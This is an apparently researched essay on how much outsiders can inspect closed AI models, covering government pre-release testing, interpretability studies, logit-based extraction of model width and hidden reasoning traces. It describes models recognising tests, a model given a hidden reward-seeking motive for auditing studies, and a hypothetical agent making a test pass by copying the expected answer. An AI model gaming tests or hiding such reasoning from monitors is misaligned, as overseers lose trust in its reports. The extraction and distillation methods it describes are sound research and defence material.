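| Secure enclave | Yes in principle, using code both sides have approved | The architecture, in the 2024 pilot, and possibly clues from timing | Both trust the chip maker |
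| Zero-knowledge proof | No, it only confirms a claim | A fingerprint of the weights | Neither has to trust the other about the calculation |
| Anthropic's inference verification | No, it only confirms a claim | Nothing to outsiders so far | Outsiders trust Anthropic |

Zero-knowledge proofs may turn out to be more useful for claims about how a developer made a model. Two groups at the AViD workshop discussed extending them to the amount of computing used in training. With such a proof, Anthropic could show that it trained a Claude model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations without revealing how it did so, and others would not have to rely on its word or an outside estimate.

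### Access by government institutes

The closest outside testing of closed models has often come from governments. The UK government set up its AI institute in 2023, and leading developers have voluntarily let it test models before release. When Anthropic decided in early 2026 that its Claude Mythos model was too dangerous to release publicly, the institute was the only non-American body with access to judge the model's safety, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. The institute published an evaluation within a week.

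The AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview had continued to improve at hacking puzzles and had improved significantly at multi-step simulated attacks. An evaluator can measure both skills with black-box access, provided the model doesn't refuse to take part. A reader therefore can't tell from the results whether the institute could also examine weights or activations, which is why Casper and colleagues want evaluators to state what access they had.

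The AI Security Institute also looks for weaknesses in developers' safeguards. *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes this voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI. Such work benefits more from deeper access, because testers can then examine a model and its filters separately.

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute for testing. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. The institute tested OpenAI's new model, Astra, at about the same time.

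In its announcement, Anthropic said only that the model was available to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to extend access to other partners, including foreign ones, as quickly as possible. It did not fully explain why a government tester that had examined the model's predecessor lacked access to the new one. Some people in Britain feared that only the US government would review the most advanced models, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

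The White House gave a fuller explanation later that month. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, relays a Politico report that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the UK institute until US officials had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to ensure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico.

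If the request came before the release, it would explain Anthropic's decision. It is harder to tell how the policy applied to Astra, though US officials may have finished testing that model sooner. None of the stated reasons was commercial, and a government's request to protect its own systems is a security reason.

On 12 October, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its early access after all. According to Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, he was "very confident" that it could test the latest models, but told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Google, Microsoft and xAI have meanwhile agreed to let the US government review their models before release.

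A secure enclave would probably not have resolved the September dispute. It could have kept Anthropic's weights from the British testers, but they would still have learned from a successful test what the model could do before the Americans had finished securing their own systems.

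## Interpretability research on closed and open models, 2024 to 2026

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability trace the calculations inside a neural network and try to describe them in terms a person can follow. An evaluator can measure whether a model will help plan a cyberattack without understanding those calculations, but most interpretability research needs more than the black-box access that developers usually sell to customers. Most of what the public knows about the internals of leading closed models has therefore come from the companies that own them, while outside researchers have worked mainly on open-weight models.

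### Why the work needs activations

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it revises layer by layer to predict the next token. A single number rarely stands for a single concept, probably because of superposition. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) explains the hypothesis that a model fits in more features than the list has numbers by giving each feature its own direction, meaning its own combination of the numbers. The directions overlap, so a researcher who reads the numbers one at a time sees several features mixed together.

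A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that researchers train to sort out the jumble. It rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few active features, drawn from a very large stock. At Anthropic, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used this version:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here x is the list of activations, fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i, dᵢ is that feature's direction, and x̂ is the autoencoder's attempt to rebuild x. Training adjusts e, c, d and b to make this loss as small as possible, on average, over a great many activations:

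L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The left-hand term is the error in reconstructing x. The other term penalizes each active feature, which pushes the autoencoder to use few of them, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose each of the model's lists had only two numbers, and the autoencoder had three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild the activation (3, 4) exactly by setting the first two features to strengths 3 and 4, or by setting the third alone to strength 5. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 7 = 0.7 for the first option and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 for the second, so training favours using the third feature. If every text that activated that feature mentioned a bridge, a researcher might label it a bridge feature.

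Nobody can calculate this loss without x. The model's written answers can't replace x, because many different activations can lead to the same words. The autoencoder also needs an enormous number of examples. OpenAI trained one on GPT-4's activations for 40 billion tokens. OpenAI has not published the length of GPT-4's lists, but GPT-3's had 12,288 numbers. With one list of that length per token and two bytes per number, the activations would fill nearly a million gigabytes. A developer that sent an outsider this much data would also have to worry that the outsider could use it to reconstruct the weights.

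Recording activations gives a researcher only a candidate label for a feature. To estimate how much each feature contributed to a particular answer, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, multiplied the feature's strength by its gradient. They also edited features directly. When they forced a profanity feature in GPT-2 to a negative value, the model produced much less profanity, though it still sometimes copied swear words from the prompt. This is much better evidence for the label than a list of texts containing swear words. The work required gradients and the ability to edit activations while the model was running, which ordinary commercial interfaces do not offer.

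### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

On 21 May 2024, Templeton and colleagues published their study of Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then selling. They trained three autoencoders on the model's middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Others responded to security flaws in code, to lying and to flattery. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into these features, because a model can represent the concept of lying without lying to users.

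Anthropic published the equations, the number of features, the results and a browser where anyone could look up a feature and see passages that activated it. It withheld the size of the model, left the units off certain charts and displayed text with a simplified tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. It said it did this because the model is proprietary "for both safety and competitive reasons".

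Omitting the units makes commercial sense. The compute needed to train an autoencoder depends on the number of features, the number of training steps and the length of the activation lists. A reader who knew the compute, the number of features and the number of steps could probably have worked out the length, which is a clue to the model's size. A safety reason for this omission is harder to see.

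Outside readers could use the browser to judge whether a label fitted the passages shown, but they could not enter a new passage to look for a counterexample or train a rival autoencoder to see whether it found the same features. They could see the effect of an edit only once, for about a day that May, when Anthropic let the public chat with a version of Claude in which it had turned up the bridge feature. The model brought the bridge into conversations about almost anything, which supported the claim for only one feature out of millions. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Sonnet from service in July 2025, so outsiders can no longer ask it even ordinary questions.

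OpenAI followed on 6 June 2024 with its study of GPT-4, in which Gao and colleagues changed the method. Charging for feature strength has a side effect, which the two-number example also shows. The diagonal feature gives a perfect reconstruction at strength 5, but the loss is lowest at 4.95, because a small error is worth the saving. Gao and colleagues dropped the charge and simply kept the k strongest features, setting the rest to zero:

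L = ‖x − x̂‖²

OpenAI's largest autoencoder had 16 million features, and only 7% were "dead", meaning they had stopped responding to any input. In Anthropic's largest autoencoder, about 65% were dead.

Gao and colleagues tested how much of GPT-4 the features captured by replacing its activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstructions. The altered GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on an older measure, which compares the damage done by the reconstruction with the damage done by wiping out the layer entirely. Wiping out the layer does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues explained this and put the 98.2% in a footnote. If they had reported only that figure, nobody outside OpenAI could have discovered that it overstated the autoencoder's quality.

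According to *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI released its code, autoencoders for GPT-2, and a viewer for features of GPT-2 and GPT-4. It did not release the GPT-4 autoencoder or explain why in the announcement. Publishing it would have revealed the length of GPT-4's activation vectors, an architectural detail that OpenAI had declined to disclose. But outsiders could not have done much with the autoencoder without access to GPT-4's activations, which it takes as input.

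Outsiders could therefore check OpenAI's method on GPT-2 but had to trust its results on GPT-4. Within three weeks of each other, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that sparse autoencoders find recognisable features in a large commercial model. Because the companies are competitors and studied different models, their agreement makes the general claim somewhat more credible, but it doesn't help verify what a particular feature does in Claude.

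### Studies of newer closed models

Anthropic has continued to publish research of this kind. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, following how features in one layer affect features in later ones. It found, for example, that when writing a rhyming couplet, the model already represented "rabbit" as a possible last word by the end of the first line.

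In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues used a method that requires even more access. They trained one copy of the model they were examining to turn an activation into a short written explanation, and another to turn the explanation back into an activation. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the better the explanation has preserved what was in it. Training these copies requires the model's weights as well as its activations.

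Anthropic used an interpretability method to investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The method's explanations suggested that the model was representing the user as a non-native English speaker long before it produced a foreign word. This led the team to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. An outsider with black-box access could have noticed the Russian answers, but finding the cause required access to both the model's internals and its training data.

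The method also found signs that the model was treating a conversation as a test without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs on 26% of problems in a well-known coding benchmark, against less than 1% of real conversations with users who had let Anthropic train on their data. The percentages are useful for comparing one test with another, but they don't estimate how often the model "believes" it is in a test, because the researchers examined only 50 tokens from each answer and counted the answer if any of them showed a sign. The finding matters to anyone who relies on black-box tests, and it required access to the model's internals.

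Anthropic released its training code, along with trained explainers for several open models, but no explainer for Claude. The announcement gives no reason, but the likely one is that an explainer for Claude is an altered copy of Claude, so publishing it would come close to publishing the model.

Outsiders apparently could not reproduce even the behaviour seen in one of the experiments. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues told Opus 4.6 that it would earn a reward for even numbers, then asked it for a random odd number, and it sometimes answered 42. They reported that this result did not seem to replicate on the public interface because it depended on the settings used to generate text, and they took this as a sign that the behaviour was fragile. Without that warning, an outsider who tried the prompt might have concluded that the paper was wrong.

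In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a method built out of gradients. For each layer ℓ, they calculated how a small change in an activation h there would alter the model's final layer at the same token and later ones, then averaged over a thousand prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

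Multiplying an activation by J, then applying the model's usual last step, gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say at some point. When Claude read made-up search results, the list included "fake" and "injection", even when its answer did not. The researchers could also swap entries in the list. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model was reading a Spanish passage, it said the passage was in French but kept writing in Spanish.

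Anthropic invited outside experts to comment before publication. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache describe several rounds of discussion, during which the company revised its report partly in response to their questions. They asked, for example, whether a concept enters this set of words all at once or gradually, and later analyses by the Anthropic team suggested that it often does so quite abruptly. Outsiders can therefore influence experiments on a closed model without having access themselves, if the developer is willing to run the experiments for them.

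| Closed model studied | Method | What the method needs | What outsiders received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, May 2024 | Sparse autoencoder | Activations and edits | Equations and a feature browser |
| GPT-4, June 2024 | Sparse autoencoder | Activations and edits | Code, autoencoders for GPT-2 and a feature viewer |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, March 2025 | Circuit tracing | Activations, gradients and edits | A code library for open-weight models, two months later |
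| Claude Opus 4.6, May 2026 | Written explanations of activations | Activations and copies of the weights | Training code and trained explainers for open models |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, July 2026 | Word lists from averaged gradients | Gradients and edits | Word lists for open models |

### Tools for open models

The table shows that developers publish their interpretability methods but withhold the models. In their technical reports, by contrast, they stopped describing their methods. A technique for examining a model does little to help a rival build one, and a company that shares the technique may get free improvements back. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's work on language model interpretability, wrote in the same commentary that he would like to use Anthropic's gradient method when auditing Gemini.

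Google DeepMind has done the most to help outside researchers study model internals. In August 2024, it released *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024), a set of sparse autoencoders for every layer of two of Google's open-weight Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and for some layers of the 27-billion version. Outside researchers already had the weights and could in principle have trained the autoencoders themselves, but Lieberum and colleagues explained that the cost of training a full set was holding back research outside industry.

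Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* introduced the second release in December 2025. It describes tools for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, up to 27 billion parameters, with more attention to the versions trained for chat. The tools include transcoders, which resemble autoencoders but reproduce a model component's output from its input. The team also said it had given basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

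Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that draws a partial diagram of the steps a model took to reach an output. The library works on popular open-weight models, and anyone can explore the diagrams on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing model features. Its page on the software index PyPI, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, offers a tutorial that reproduces some of Lindsey and colleagues' findings using a free online processor. The worked examples use a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and a Llama model with 1 billion.

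The obstacle to studying larger open models is the cost of hardware rather than secrecy. The weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, so storing them alone takes eleven of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte processors. Few university groups have that many to spare. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a publicly funded American project led from Northeastern University, runs large open models on shared machines. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes both NDIF and NNsight, the programming library researchers use to request that activations be recorded or changed.

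The Fabric provides the kind of research interface that auditors have asked closed developers to provide, and it shows that remote work on activations is technically practical. Anthropic or OpenAI would also need to watch for users trying to reconstruct their models' weights. The Fabric doesn't need to do this because anyone can already download the weights of the models it runs.

In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of two gpt-oss models, with about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, and they let outsiders examine the internals of a recent OpenAI model. OpenAI did not publish the training data. It launched GPT-5 two days after the gpt-oss release and did not release that model's weights.

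Ready-made tools therefore exist mostly for models far smaller than the ones people pay for. Vladimir Nesov's revised guess for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 series was 450 billion active parameters. If that is roughly right, those models are about 17 times the size of the largest model Gemma Scope covers.

### Whether findings carry over

The best-documented test concerns introspection. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added the activation pattern for a known concept to Claude's activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the addition about 20% of the time and almost never claimed to detect one when nothing had been added. An attempt to repeat this on Llama 3.1 405B failed, which made the ability look specific to Claude.

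Later work on open models suggests otherwise. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba. They added a concept while the model processed the opening exchange of a conversation, removed it, and only then asked the question. The text of that exchange was fixed in advance, so the model could not simply notice that its own writing had turned strange.

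When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked the model plainly whether it detected an added concept, the probability of a "yes" was 0.2% without one and 0.3% with one. When they first gave the model a document explaining how such detection might work, the probability rose from 0.8% without a concept to 39.9% with one. They also looked at what the model would have answered if its calculation had stopped early. The probability of a "yes" came close to 100% around layer 60 of 64, and the last few layers then lowered it again. Someone who read only the model's answers could easily have concluded that it had not detected the concept.

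This offers another explanation for the failure on the Llama model, where the ability may have been present but hidden. If Claude's last layers suppress the signal in the same way, the 20% figure is an underestimate. Only Anthropic can check this, and it could do so in an afternoon.

The evidence for introspection has some weaknesses. On questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, adding a concept shifted the model's answers by up to 25.8 percentage points, so some of the effect could be general confusion. But adding a concept hardly changed its answers to simple factual questions, and adding random noise had almost no effect on the question about detection. Confusion also would not explain how the model sometimes identified the added concept. Under the best conditions, it named "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89%, though it never identified "cats"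 or "bread".

The document that helped the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model also raised a larger Qwen model's accuracy to 88.6%, but it cut Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than guessing. Since Qwen and Llama responded to the same document in opposite ways, a researcher can't assume that Claude resembles either of them.

The gradient method gives similar results. Nanda repeated the core experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B and confirmed the main claim, that the model stores intermediate steps of its reasoning in a form the method can read. To name the capital of the country that makes champagne, for example, a model has to identify France before it can answer Paris. In certain layers of Claude, swapping the intermediate step changed the answer much more than swapping the answer itself, which is good evidence that the model reasons in two steps. On some of the prompts Nanda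 examined in Qwen, however, the two swaps worked about equally well. He was persuaded of the general finding but expected some of the more detailed ones not to hold across models.

Even two models from the same developer can respond differently to similar edits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the rhyming experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, trying to make the model end its couplet with "mouse" instead of "rabbit". Replacing the activation at the end of the opening line worked consistently on Claude 3.5 Haiku but had no effect on Opus 4.6. A gentler edit worked on Opus about half the time. The comparison isn't perfect because they edited Haiku at a different layer, where earlier research had located the planning.

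Methods developed on closed models have generally worked on open ones, and broad findings, such as that models plan ahead or store intermediate steps, have generally held too. Specific findings have often failed to replicate, which limits how far an open model can substitute for a closed one. A successful replication on Qwen shows that Anthropic's method works and that its discovery is probably not specific to Claude. It can't confirm that Claude Opus 4.6 showed signs of recognising 26% of the problems in a benchmark as tests, because that claim is about one model and only Anthropic has its weights. Claims of this kind matter most to a regulator or a customer deciding whether to trust a model.

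It is harder to tell whether findings from open models also hold for closed ones. Most outside research starts on an open model, and only a closed model's developer can test the results on that model. A developer that does so has no obligation to publish an awkward result.

### What full weights leave unexplained

A model too complicated for anyone to understand, Rudin's other kind of black box, remains one even without secrecy. OpenAI's researchers had complete access to GPT-4, but their 16 million features still accounted for only part of its behaviour. Many of the features had no clear pattern, and the company said it had no good way to check whether an interpretation was right. It thought a full map might need billions or even trillions of features.

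The usual scores for features are also less reliable than they look. Researchers often have a language model write a description of a feature, then measure how well the description predicts when the feature is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) compared trained networks with networks that had random weights. A random network has learned nothing, so if its features score about as well, a high score can't show that a feature reflects something the model learned. Editing a feature gives stronger evidence, because turning up the bridge feature made Claude talk about the bridge.

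Written explanations are easier to read than features, but they can be false. They sometimes refer to phrases that do not appear in the text. Researchers can catch these errors by checking the text, but they have no equivalent check for false statements about the model's internal reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the explainer is itself a black box, so researchers who use it are relying on one model that nobody fully understands to describe another.

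Many university groups could afford the main stage of training an explainer for Gemma 3 27B. It took a day and a half on 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, or 576 processor-hours, which would cost between about $1,200 and $2,300 at $2 to $4 an hour. Training an explainer for a model the size of Opus would cost far more, but outsiders cannot find out how much.

Anthropic has also tested how much access to a model's internals helps an auditor. Its researchers gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden motive by training it to do whatever it thought the scoring system used in its training would reward. The motive produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into recipes. The researchers then had AI agents look for the cause. Without the training data, agents that could read written explanations of the model's activations succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Agents with other interpretability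 tools succeeded less than 3% of the time.

The better-equipped agent did perform better, but it still failed in at least 85% of its attempts, on a model with a fault planted for it to find. Searching the training data was a more direct route to the fault. The researchers had taught the model its motive partly through made-up documents about a fictional Oxford study of scoring systems. Agents that could search the text from the early stage of training often typed in "reward model" and found those documents almost immediately. The researchers considered the explanations of the model's activations almost a distraction for these agents.

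## Restrictions on output probabilities and reasoning traces, from 2024

Since 2024, developers of closed models have restricted the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words, as well as its reasoning traces, because even ordinary outputs can disclose some of what the developers keep secret. The probabilities can reveal part of the model's architecture, and rivals can use the traces to train their own models.

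### What word scores reveal

Before a language model chooses its next token, it gives a score to every token in its vocabulary. The last step of the calculation is a multiplication:

z = Wh

Here h is the hidden vector, a list of activations from the end of the network. W is a matrix of weights with one row per token, and z is the list of scores that a standard formula turns into probabilities. The length of h is the model's hidden width, which OpenAI withheld for GPT-4.

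Suppose a model has a hidden width of 2 and a vocabulary of five words, whose rows in W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, −1).

| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | cat | dog | fish | bird | horse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| B | (1, 3) | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | −2 |
| C | (4, 7) | 4 | 7 | 11 | 15 | −3 |

An outsider can see from the scores alone that row C equals row A plus twice row B. Any further prompt will also give a combination of A and B, because two hidden numbers determine all five scores. The rank of the table is the largest number of rows that can be picked so that none is a combination of the others. Here the rank is 2, which is the hidden width. The same reasoning applies to a real model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden width in the thousands.

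Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this principle on five OpenAI models, with the company's permission.

| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
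| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. It asked the researchers not to publish the two GPT-3.5 widths, but agreed that disclosing the others did no harm because it had retired those models. The researchers also recovered W for ada and babbage, but could not distinguish it from versions in which the hidden numbers had been mixed together. To protect the weights, they did not try this on the other three models.

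W is a small part of a large model, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to get at the layers behind it. The width is more useful to a competitor. Working independently, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimated a width of about 4,096 for GPT-3.5 Turbo for under $1,000. The smallest LLaMA and one of the Pythia models, both open, have that width and about 7 billion parameters each. If the estimate is right, GPT-3.5 Turbo may have been far smaller than GPT-3, whose width was 12,288, though a mixture-of-experts design could hold many more parameters at the same width. Evidence that such a small model could run a popular chatbot would have been useful to a competitor.

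OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces before the Carlini paper came out, to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. The paper's suggestions included limiting a setting that makes chosen words more or less likely, which some customers use to control a model's wording. It also described a way to make a model look wider than it is, which would give outsiders a false figure for its width rather than no figure.

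Finlayson and colleagues thought providers might do better to leave the probabilities available. The pattern in a model's scores works as a signature that customers could use to detect whether a provider had changed the model without telling them. Unlike the cryptographic proofs that Anthropic and others are developing, this check did not need the provider's help. Restricting the probabilities protected a modest secret but removed one of the few ways outsiders could verify which model was running.

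### Why OpenAI hid o1's reasoning

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering. Users could see a model-written summary of the chain of thought but not the original text. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributed the decision to "user experience, competitive advantage, and the option to pursue the chain of thought monitoring".

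Monitoring here means reading traces for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to manipulate the user. OpenAI argued that this works only if the model can write freely, so the company must not train the trace to be polite or to comply with its policies. It did not want to show users the unpolished text that would result, though it acknowledged that hiding the trace had disadvantages.

According to *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, from Asimov's Addendum, developers who built products on o1 paid for every token of the reasoning trace but did not receive even the summary that ordinary users saw. The programmer Simon Willison was unhappy with the decision to hide the reasoning. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, he interpreted "competitive advantage" as stopping other companies from training their models on o1's reasoning.

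A reasoning trace falls between a document and a model's internals. Anyone can read it without gradients or a sparse autoencoder, and publishing it does not expose the weights. But the model generates a new trace for every question, so the developer can't check each one before release as it would a technical report.

Unlike a single copy of the weights, a single reasoning trace is worth almost nothing to a rival, but millions of traces make a training set. A company that shows traces to every customer can't easily stop a few customers from collecting them in bulk.

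### From visible traces to summaries

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that showed its full traces. Hiding them would have achieved little, because anyone running the model on their own computers can read all of its output. Anthropic also showed raw traces when it launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet early that year.

Google and Anthropic both cut back access to raw reasoning traces within months. In May 2025 Google replaced the raw traces of Gemini 2.5 Pro with summaries in AI Studio, its website for developers. Developers had been using the traces to find where a prompt went wrong. One wrote on Google's forum that they now had to guess, according to VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*. Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google DeepMind, replied in the forum thread *Massive Regression*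 that very few users of the Gemini app read the traces, so summaries made a better product. He agreed that developers had good reasons to want the raw traces, and expected that they might one day become "a critical requirement of all AI systems".

Kilpatrick did not mention competitors, but he said Google had removed raw traces from its API months earlier while leaving them on the website. Text is easiest to collect in bulk through an API, so the order of events fits a worry about copying better than a wish to simplify the app. VentureBeat also described the hidden traces as a competitive moat.

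With the Claude 4 models, Anthropic began having a different model summarise Claude's longer traces. At launch, it said only about 5% of traces were long enough to need this. Anthropic's developer guide, *Extended thinking*, said customers would rarely need the full text and told those who did to contact the sales team. Amazon Web Services' guide to the same models, also titled *Extended thinking*, gave "preventing misuse" as a reason for the summaries.

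### Copying as a ground for secrecy

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but they object when competitors distill those models without permission.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused DeepSeek of "inappropriately" distilling OpenAI's models to train R1, according to Built In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*. OpenAI had hidden o1's raw reasoning traces from the start, so if Altman was right, DeepSeek presumably either trained mostly on the models' answers or found a way around the restriction.

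The accusations became more detailed in February 2026. OpenAI told American lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on its work, as The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reported. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also accused DeepSeek of asking Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, and Moonshot of trying to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

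DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges, though a few well-chosen exchanges can be valuable. Anthropic based its findings on account records that outsiders can't inspect. In September, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected similar allegations by the American government, calling distillation a neutral and widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. That description is accurate, and Anthropic says much the same, but it doesn't address the allegation of fraudulent accounts.

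American developers now describe copying mainly as a safety problem. They argue that a rival can copy a model's skill at hacking or biology without copying the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests. The first heading in OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, is "Why distillation is a safety issue". OpenAI's public explanation has shifted towards safety, as Ilya Sutskever predicted in 2023, but the company still has a commercial interest in preventing copying.

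### Whether hiding traces prevents copying

*OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes an experiment in OpenAI's November document on how much a rival gains from full traces. OpenAI had one of its strongest models do programming and defensive security work. It then trained two copies of another model, one on summaries of the traces and one on the full text. Both copies then received some reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and OpenAI tested them on two measures of hacking skill.

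| Test | Summaries, before reinforcement learning | Full traces, before | Summaries, after | Full traces, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 13.9% | 20.3% | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | 1.5% | 13.3% | 30.6% | 38.4% |

These scores are for models that could reason at great length. When OpenAI limited them to much shorter reasoning after the reinforcement learning, the model trained on summaries scored 18.0% on ExploitBench, higher than the 13.6% for the model trained on full traces. Full traces therefore seem to help most with long problems. The results support the safety argument, since the traces came from legitimate work and training on them still gave the model skills an attacker could use. They are equally good evidence that full traces would help a commercial rival.

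However, an academic study from two months earlier, *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026), found that data easily available from current commercial interfaces could improve a model's reasoning as much as stolen traces did, once the copier added reinforcement learning. The researchers concluded that a defence probably fails if it leaks enough information to reconstruct a trace approximately.

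The two studies may be compatible. OpenAI used only light reinforcement learning, which narrowed the gap on one test and widened it on the other. A determined copier would use more. OpenAI also compared full traces with its own summaries, while Javaheri and colleagues tested what an attacker could assemble. I would guess hiding traces makes copying harder without preventing it.

Developers have also sometimes failed to keep reasoning traces hidden. In *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced the summary of an August paper in which researchers recovered hidden traces from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. OpenAI then disclosed that a coordinated campaign to extract its models' reasoning had begun in July. In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, OpenAI wrote that the operators had manipulated the models rather than broken its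 encryption.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since tightened their defences. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimated that new measures had reduced the amount of data copiers were harvesting by 90% to 99%. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier questions succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original protections, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic said it blocked fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. 日本時事新聞 noted that OpenAI's document gave no such figure.

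### What a summary leaves out

OpenAI uses its models' reasoning traces to monitor them. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes this monitoring as one of several layers of defence. Outsiders who receive only summaries can't monitor the traces themselves or check how well OpenAI does it.

Suppose a programming model can't fix a bug and writes in its trace that it will make the test pass by copying the expected answer into the code. A summary of the trace might read "adjusted the code to satisfy the test". That wouldn't be false, but a researcher looking for cheating would probably not recognize it from the summary.

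Summaries also make it hard to measure how often something happens. If 40 traces in 1,000 mention cheating and the summaries preserve 10 of those mentions, a researcher will report 1% instead of 4% and have no way to correct the figure. Comparisons over time are also unreliable because, as Amazon warns in its guide, the instructions given to the summarising model may change. An apparent improvement in Claude's honesty could therefore come from a change in the summariser. Customers can't check their bills either, because they pay for the full trace and the number of tokens they see doesn't match the number charged.

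Hiding reasoning traces is a more immediate problem for companies that let AI agents work unsupervised. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that the trace often contains the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions, so hiding it lets a faulty process run longer before anyone notices.

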